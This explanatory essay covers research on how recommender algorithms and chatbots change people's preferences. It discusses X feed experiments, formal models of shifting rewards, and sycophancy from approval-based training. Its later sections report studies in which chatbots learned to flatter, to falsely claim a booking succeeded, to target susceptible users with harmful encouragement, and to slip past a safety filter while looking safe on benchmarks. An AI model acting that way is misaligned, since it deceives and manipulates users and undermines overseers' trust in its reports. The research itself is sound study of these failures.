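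Two later experiments on X, both independent of the company, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 US election. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, and the extension moved posts containing at least four of these kinds up or down in the feed. The experiment lasted ten days, starting with a three-day baseline in which feeds were left unchanged.

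In the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Moving hostile posts down in participants' feeds cut exposure to them by 91% and raised warmth by 2.11 degrees compared with a control group. Adding about eleven such posts a day lowered warmth by 2.48 degrees. The confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 for the increase and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the decrease, so the true effects could be close to zero. The preprint compares each change to about three years of the long-run trend in American partisan hostility, which makes a two-degree shift sound large.

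People's anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 while they were scrolling, but had returned to normal by the survey afterwards. The final survey came one day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

Gauthier and colleagues instead studied X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for an average of seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Beforehand, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from each other.

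| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
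| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These effects are small. About 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, but the sample was too small to be sure.

### Why the results differ

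Switching an algorithm off doesn't undo all the effects of switching it on, because people still follow the accounts it led them to. The algorithm on X led people to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Even the chronological feeds of those who switched then contained more conservative posts, with one estimate from a small subsample putting the increase at 60%.

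This looks a lot like the loop in the simulations, where exposure leads to a choice that leads to more exposure, except that the choice here is a follow instead of a click. It could also explain the null result at Meta, since almost any effect of the algorithm would have happened years before anyone switched it off. I find this the most plausible single explanation, but it isn't proven.

People's original feeds were not randomly assigned, so those who had actively chosen the chronological feed may differ from the others in ways that affect how they respond. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but personality differences could still contribute to it.

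Studies in which people leave a platform altogether fit the explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, deactivation lowered reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

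Dislike of the other party changed within a week in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, but not over seven weeks in the experiment that switched on X's algorithm. This may be because Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, removing most of them from view, while the algorithm changed the whole feed. The algorithm shifted the feed's politics only modestly, raising the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and it cut the share of posts from news outlets from 26.7% to 11.3%. Such a broad change could easily leave dislike of the other party unchanged.

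The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take far longer than a few weeks to change. If so, these experiments are better at detecting belief drift than value drift. The results may also depend on the platform and period, since companies change their algorithms without notice and platform owners have different goals for them.

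### Causing a change and seeking one

None of these experiments shows a system trying to change preferences. In the reranking experiment, the researchers chose which posts to move, so they measured the effect of hostile posts, not the aims of X's algorithm. Moving those posts did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reshared things, although a larger study might find a small effect. If hostility adds little engagement, training a recommender for engagement gives it little incentive to produce hostility.

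The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closer, because it tested the algorithm that X used. Engagement rose and opinions shifted, but an algorithm that only predicts which post someone will like today could produce both results. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and if popular posts happened to lean conservative, readers' opinions could shift as a side effect. The preferences of X's owner could also have shaped the ranking.

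To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the system would do if people's opinions could not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation by comparing what the same recommender suggests when trained with users who respond to it and when trained with users whose preferences stay fixed. A more practical sign would be a run of suggestions that get few clicks at first but reliably come before a change in taste and a rise in clicks, like the right-wing articles in their simulation.

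Outsiders can't do either with a commercial feed. Carroll and colleagues point out that Twitter published parts of its recommendation code but not the model weights needed to audit for manipulation. Platforms could run such tests themselves, but publishing evidence of manipulation would damage their reputations.

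## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

A company that knew exactly how its system changes people would still have to choose between serving a person's preferences from before the change and those from after it. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues use the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. The assistant has to choose which request to follow. They compare eight possible ways to make this choice in a mathematical model, which assumes that the system already knows every set of preferences a person could come to have and how its actions would lead from one to another. Real systems know far less, but the assumption shows which difficulties would remain even with perfect measurement.

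### A model in which the judge can change

The standard model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The thermostat described earlier fits this model, with the room temperature as the state. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds the person who does the scoring:

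M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ that the person could be in.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person would give this step when in state θ.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when using θ to score every step. Sometimes one policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach, and the system can follow it. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the DR-MDP normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to decide which θ to use for scoring each step, because the DR-MDP doesn't determine this.

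Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have a single set of true preferences beneath their changing ones, which an AI could serve without having to choose among them. They argue that nobody could recover such a set even if it existed. Methods for learning preferences from behaviour confuse them with moods, false beliefs and mistakes, so a weak chess player might appear to be trying to lose. Correcting for this would require a complete model of human error. The alternative would be to question people when they are fully informed, calm and impartial, but nobody fully meets those conditions.

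### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions very differently depending on which state he is in.

| Bob's state | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
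| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a believer, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose that Bob's current preferences score each step. Natural Bob scores the first showing, which costs 100, and influenced Bob scores the other H − 1, which earn 100 each:

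−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Influencing Bob earns a total of zero after two steps and a positive total from the third. Doing nothing earns 10H over H steps. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. Over ten steps, they earn 800 and 100. A system trained this way will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever H exceeds 2. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment.

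A defender of this objective could reply that Bob really does gain if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this reply assumes Bob's scores can be added up over time and his two states compared on a single scale. Natural Bob could block the influence by reporting a score of −10,000 instead of −100, but influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep escalating without end.

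Another of their examples is harder to defend. A person who starts in state A gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influence moves the person to state B, where the scores are 25 and 20. In both states, the person prefers being left alone by 5 points. But over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, while influencing them at every step except the last earns 185. The system therefore scores higher by moving the person into a state where they rate everything higher, even though they would rather be left alone in either state.

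### Reward lock-in

If the system instead scores every step by Bob's initial preferences, and he starts out natural, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he happens to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their more realistic example, a therapy chatbot learns a model of Charlie's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot is then trained to maximise that model's score over long conversations, it may encourage those patterns, though Charlie might otherwise have come to question them.

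Lock-in can also block harmless changes. Suppose a player in a cooking game only likes delivering finished dishes, but would start to enjoy handling onions after doing it once. The player notices that carrying an onion on the way back would help the team with almost no extra effort. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to stop them from picking it up, because that would change those preferences. Periodic retraining wouldn't necessarily help, because a person who is already locked in may sincerely ask for more of the same.

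An AI system that serves a person's initial preferences can also cause the person to lose them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. A system that serves his initial preferences will still push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this loses him 10 points per step under his new preferences.

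### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays even over a single step |
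| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Produces lock-in, or pushes Derek into a life he hates |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can't value improvements that only the system could bring, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but only policies that leave the natural preference shift unchanged are allowed | Often allows the system to do little or nothing |
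| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Can favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose that set, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | Often allows only doing nothing |

RLHF, the usual way of training chatbots, resembles final reward because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their view. It also resembles myopic reward because each rating covers a single response.

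ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every reachable version of the person considers the policy at least as good as the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total when θ scores every step, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. It can't do anything to Bob, because natural Bob objects to any influence.

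No better formula of this kind could solve the whole problem. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once energised she scores them at 100 and −100. Bob's case has the same numbers, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat both cases the same way. Designers could add the missing facts to the model, such as whether the content is true, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that they could do this for every situation a general assistant encounters.

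### Shorter and longer horizons

Developers can also change the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. With a horizon of one or two steps, a system trained on real-time reward does not influence Bob. A short horizon rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. It also leaves less time for other kinds of influence to make up for the reward they lose at first.

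Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for people with two cognitive states, where nothing is random and the change is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, real-time reward will favour influence once the horizon is long enough.

But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. A clickbait headline gets a click today but disappoints the reader, who then values the service less. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step shows the headline, while one with a longer horizon also accounts for the later drop in the reader's opinion of the service.

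Some kinds of influence score higher than doing nothing only at medium horizons. In one example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A real service can influence people in many ways at once, each with its own range of horizons where it gives the higher total. Lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait might, for instance, reward the system for encouraging addictive use.

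A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the person's whole session will last, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses only one video at a time, but the length of the session also depends on the videos it will show later. The company then repeatedly retrains the predictor on data from the latest version. Carroll and colleagues show that this process amounts to a standard reinforcement-learning method, which converges on the best long-term strategy if the predictions are accurate enough. Real predictions are noisy, audiences change and companies add other filters, so nobody knows how close actual recommenders come to that strategy.

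### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues address the incentive more directly by changing which effects of an action count towards the AI's score. They divide the world into a part that designers know how to score and a "delicate" part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, since ranking them could be unethical, and designers might not trust themselves to do it even if it were acceptable.

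Leaving beliefs out of the reward function doesn't remove the incentive to change them, because beliefs also affect what the person clicks on. A path-specific objective instead scores each action as if the person's beliefs had developed the way they would after a default action, such as doing nothing. Farquhar and colleagues tried a specific form of this rule on the simulated news recommender.

If the default is that the system does nothing, the calculation judges every step by Bob's natural preferences, the ones he would have without the system's influence, however many conspiracy theories it shows him. Each showing scores −100, so influencing Bob never raises the total score.

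Estimating how the delicate state would have developed is hard because it requires describing a world in which the system behaved differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't in general identify these effects beyond a single step. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change.

Even with a perfect estimate, the method removes only the incentive to use a person's beliefs as a means. It is safe if side effects on those beliefs are rarely harmful, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already face influence from many directions. But they also describe someone for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalising. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise this person would still do so by offering that content.

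For this reason, Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of an incentive for influence. An objective has one if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing, whether or not that change earns the reward. They also group path-specific objectives with the natural shifts reward, an objective that fails in Derek's case. His ambition would have persisted without the system, so poetry still counts as a success under that objective after he has come to hate it.

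### Preferences about preferences

All these methods ignore whether people welcome the change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a recommender gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms, he would welcome the change. His wish is a meta-preference, a preference about his own preferences. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowledge of meta-preferences.

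Meta-preferences also show when it would be wrong to prevent a change. Someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys something they wish they didn't, and a system that protects their current tastes could keep them from losing the taste for it. Alice's first instruction fits this pattern, since she expected to want unhealthy food and didn't want to give in to that wish. Ashton and Franklin add that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that too.

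Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change a person's meta-preferences first, and so gain their approval for whatever it did next. It is also unclear how much authority a meta-preference should have. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. People who mildly wish they liked opera may still be better served by the music they love. Many theories say that a person's real interests are the preferences they would have after calm and informed reflection, but favoring those preferences is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

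DR-MDPs can't express any of this directly, because R_θ scores what happens in the world, not the change in the person's preferences from θ to θ′. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting people score such changes.

### Asking before the change or afterwards

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should tell people how an item is likely to change their preferences and ask whether they accept the change. Film classification similarly warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. The case for asking first is that the person can still refuse. If Alice would be horrified to learn that her assistant was going to soothe away her health worries, she can say so while she still has them.

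But people can't always judge a change in advance. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices such as whether to become a parent. People who have never had a child can't fully know what it will be like for them, and having one may change what they care about. They can consent to the change, but only without knowing its value. Paul suggests that they decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That may help people deciding for themselves, but it gives an assistant little guidance about whether to push someone into a new life.

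Asking afterwards avoids this problem, because the person now knows what the change is like. Diana may be glad that her trainer nudged her, and students often value a subject only once they understand it. On this view, the later judgement deserves more weight because it draws on more experience. But the conspiracy theories that change Bob's beliefs also produce his approval, so his approval is poor evidence that the change was good for him.

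Even without manipulation, a person's later approval can be misleading. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Asking for consent beforehand has a similar problem, because the system's wording can influence the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they are told the chance of survival instead of the equivalent chance of death.

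Kanwal and Tran therefore make reflective endorsement only one of several conditions. Preferences should also develop coherently, rest on sound knowledge, stay within limits on manipulation, and leave people more capable of acting when the future is uncertain. They describe alignment as a control problem in which designers regulate how AI systems influence preferences over time, since some influence is unavoidable. They also separate short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and lasting values. This distinction helps in Alice's case because her request for fast food is a short-term want, while her first instruction concerned a longer-term goal.

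Bob's approval would fail the condition about knowledge, even though he sincerely endorses his new beliefs. But the conditions can conflict, for instance when someone reflects carefully and still prefers a comforting belief to an accurate one. Regulating a person's long-term values also requires more knowledge of that person, and perhaps more influence over them, than filling a dinner order, so a system that does this could do more damage if its designers chose the conditions badly.

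### How the change came about

Suppose two people end up with the same political opinion, one after hearing a good argument and the other after seeing subliminal messages. Most people would accept the first change and object to the second. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preference" for a preference for one process of change over another. A major advantage of judging the process is that nobody has to decide which opinions or tastes are best.

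There are several accounts of what makes a process bad. In one that Franklin and colleagues discuss, subliminal influence undermines autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. In another, influence is manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Ashton and Franklin don't think manipulation has to be hidden, since people can know how a technique works and still fall for it. They emphasise that manipulation happens without the target's permission.

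These tests exclude some influence that most people accept. Kanwal and Tran point to a tradition going back to Aristotle in which moral education shapes children's desires through habit, long before they can reflect on them. Public health programmes deliberately try to change smokers' preferences. The tests may also allow influence that should worry us. Nora's chatbot gave her reasons she could think about, but only ones that supported what she already suspected. A test based on process would have to cover which reasons the system left out, as well as whether it gave any.

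Developers face a related difficulty when they train an AI on moral judgements that change over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which the AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If people's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, the AI should follow those. If people stop considering all the information in front of them, it may be better to keep their earlier answers. Developers therefore can't choose between answers by date alone and need to know why they changed. This supports judging the process behind a change, but a record of answers may not contain the information needed to do so.

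### Several selves in one life

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considers someone who wanted for years to be a poet and no longer does. When younger, this person wanted to write poetry later in life whether or not they would still care about it. If that wish still counts, they have some reason to write poems now. But then people would also have some reason to pursue every strong ambition they have abandoned, which is hard to accept.

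Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) combines the values of past, present and future selves in a weighted average. This is more flexible than serving one self, because each self counts without having a veto. But the result depends on the weights. If natural Bob and influenced Bob each get half the weight, showing conspiracy theories scores 0 per step and doing nothing scores −45, so turning him into a believer comes out ahead. Doing nothing scores higher only if natural Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. This is a crude use of the idea, since influenced Bob might never exist, and it is doubtful that a self the system might create should have any say in whether to create it. The average also assumes that both Bobs' scores are on the same scale, which Carroll and colleagues question.

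Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no definitive notion of the best policy for an AI to follow when people's preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and relatives in acceptable ways without one. A friend can encourage someone to exercise and stop if they say no twice. But an assistant with millions of users makes this kind of judgement far more often, and its developer may profit if it decides one way rather than the other.

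Lock-in can also affect many people at once. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could stop a whole society's values from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions, social networks and differences between people across a population, rather than for one user. It criticises personalised assistants that serve a user's currently inferred preferences, because they fail to account for changes in the user and in society. An assistant could serve each person's present views and still slow a change that people would otherwise have made together.

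## How training on approval makes chatbots agree

Most chatbots learn from people's approval of their answers. If people rate agreeable answers higher, a reward model trained on those ratings learns to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot agree more often. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the evidence.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gathered early evidence for each of these steps. They first tested the outcome by giving five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta the same requests with and without a hint of the user's opinion. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. A wrong guess from the user, even a hesitant one, cut accuracy by up to 27%. When the user replied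 "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

### When agreement is the right answer

It is hard to judge whether a chatbot agrees too much by counting how often it agrees, because users are often right. Someone in distress may also need comfort more than a correction. An assistant has good reason to reconsider when a knowledgeable person objects, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how far it should defer.

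Comparing a chatbot's answers with and without the user's opinion deals with part of this problem. The argument or poem being judged stays the same, so a different verdict must come from the opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts agreement only when the user's stance is false, and excludes errors the model makes without any hint from the user. Kindness needn't count as sycophancy under either method, because a chatbot can comfort people and still correct them.

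This is harder when nobody knows the right answer, as with Nora's friend. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticises the field for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Similar answers may have different causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program given only the answers identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated all three perfectly from its fourteenth layer onward. A fix for one mode might therefore leave the others in place.

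### From ratings to a reward

Sharma and colleagues studied what people reward using 15,000 pairs of answers, collected by Anthropic, in which people had chosen the answer they preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model based on these comparisons correctly predicted people's choices in 71.3% of new pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also rewarded truthful answers.

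The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. It scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time.

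Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's misconceptions, so their errors aren't evidence that they wanted their own views confirmed. They had no internet access and may have been unable to tell which reply was true. The test was also deliberately hard, because each agreeable reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

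### How optimisation amplifies a bias

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when training uses a reward like this one. In the idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability:

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)·exp(β·r(x, y))

π_base is the model before this stage, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training pushes towards high-reward answers. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer earns 1 and every correction earns 0, agreement rises to about 40% with β at 1 and 65% with β at 2.

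The general formula for the change in agreement is:

change = p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here p₁ and p₀ are the original shares of agreeing and correcting answers, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) within those two groups, and Z is the average of exp(βr) over all answers. Agreement rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. The product p₁p₀ is near zero when the model almost always gives the same kind of answer, so training amplifies agreement least where the model was already nearly certain to correct the user.

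Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without making the average reward higher for agreement. The usual reward model converts the probability of winning a comparison into log-odds, which give extra weight to lopsided results. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, their average log-odds are about −0.09, so answers that correct the user get a slightly higher reward on average.

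For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the rest. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that the reward model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

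Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. They haven't tested this, but it would matter for thumbs-up buttons, which collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

### What approval doesn't explain

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so some of the behaviour must come from earlier training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 saved versions of five families of open models. The earliest version in each family is the base model, which has only learned to continue text.

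In one study, researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence changed the models' answer probabilities. It changed them in every base model, and the change was larger when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But a sentence that only mentioned an option had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so much of the effect could be due to priming rather than trust.

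The tendency to give up an answer when the user objects had a different origin. Base models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user named another option after the model had answered, the models with further training adopted it 61–100% of the time, compared with 12–52% when the user put the same sentence before the question.

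In several model families, a model's confidence in its original answer had almost no effect on whether it switched to the named option. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would give up uncertain answers more readily. Their test separates reasonable deference from sycophancy without assuming that a model should never change its answer.

Training stages that didn't use ratings sometimes introduced this behaviour. In the Tülu-3 family, the model gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and later training on preference comparisons reduced the problem. In the OLMo-2 family, the problem grew at every stage. Training on approval can make a model agree more, but the model can also learn to agree from the examples it imitates. These experiments mostly used small models that answered with a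 single letter, so models that reason at length may behave differently.

### Training on users' own ratings

A paid rater usually judges a conversation without revealing anything to the model, but a user's messages can show what kind of answer that user will reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated training on users' ratings to see whether a model would use this information.

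They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and repeated four steps.

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, played by another language model, for one or two turns.
2. The simulated users' reactions become thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.
3. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from individual good and bad ratings, makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.
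4. The updated chatbot starts the next round of conversations.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four settings they tried.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
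| Advice on a risky choice | Having gone ahead, because the experience was pleasant at first | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These results assume that every user rewards the harmful answer. Williams and colleagues also tested the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The trained chatbot gave the 2% harmful encouragement and still gave the others appropriate advice. This received higher ratings overall than treating everyone alike, because most users marked harmful encouragement down. The pattern also appeared when the notes didn't mention gullibility, so a model can learn to use other cues.

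Mixing ordinary safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, scores on those tests often did not change, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were susceptible.

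Another remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and began discouraging people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the easily recognised lie, but training still rewarded the chatbot for avoiding bad news.

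Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they concede that their setup for advice on risky choices is unrealistic. Their conversations were too short to show drift in beliefs or values. In the therapy setting, the chatbot learned which users already wanted encouragement, which doesn't require changing what anyone wants. Training over as many as ten steps didn't produce significantly more harm, but the training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about what a chatbot would learn under a better method.

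### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined a new reward based on users' ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. In a small user trial, the company looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Flattering answers can do well on such measures, so the trial was likely to repeat any error in the reward. OpenAI gave these favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update.

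By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. Restoring the previous version took about another 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the chatbot had praised almost any idea and supported delusions.

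In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could penalise flattery that people later regret. But Carroll and colleagues showed in their work on changing reward functions that optimising over a longer period can also reward other kinds of influence. A user whose beliefs have shifted may remain satisfied for a long time.

### Training for warmth

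Developers can make a chatbot more sycophantic without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations with chatbots, had the answers rewritten in a warmer style, and trained five models to imitate the warmer answers. The rewriting instructions, printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep every fact while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings.

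The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. The gap was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, without necessarily suggesting an answer, and 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but these averages better describe the typical effect.

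Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' additional errors. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests they hadn't simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesize that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that a model trained on the warm style learns to avoid it too.

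This complicates the defence that agreement is kind. A model can be warm without giving false answers, but ordinary training for warmth can make false answers more likely. Simply instructing models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

### Sycophancy rates in recent models

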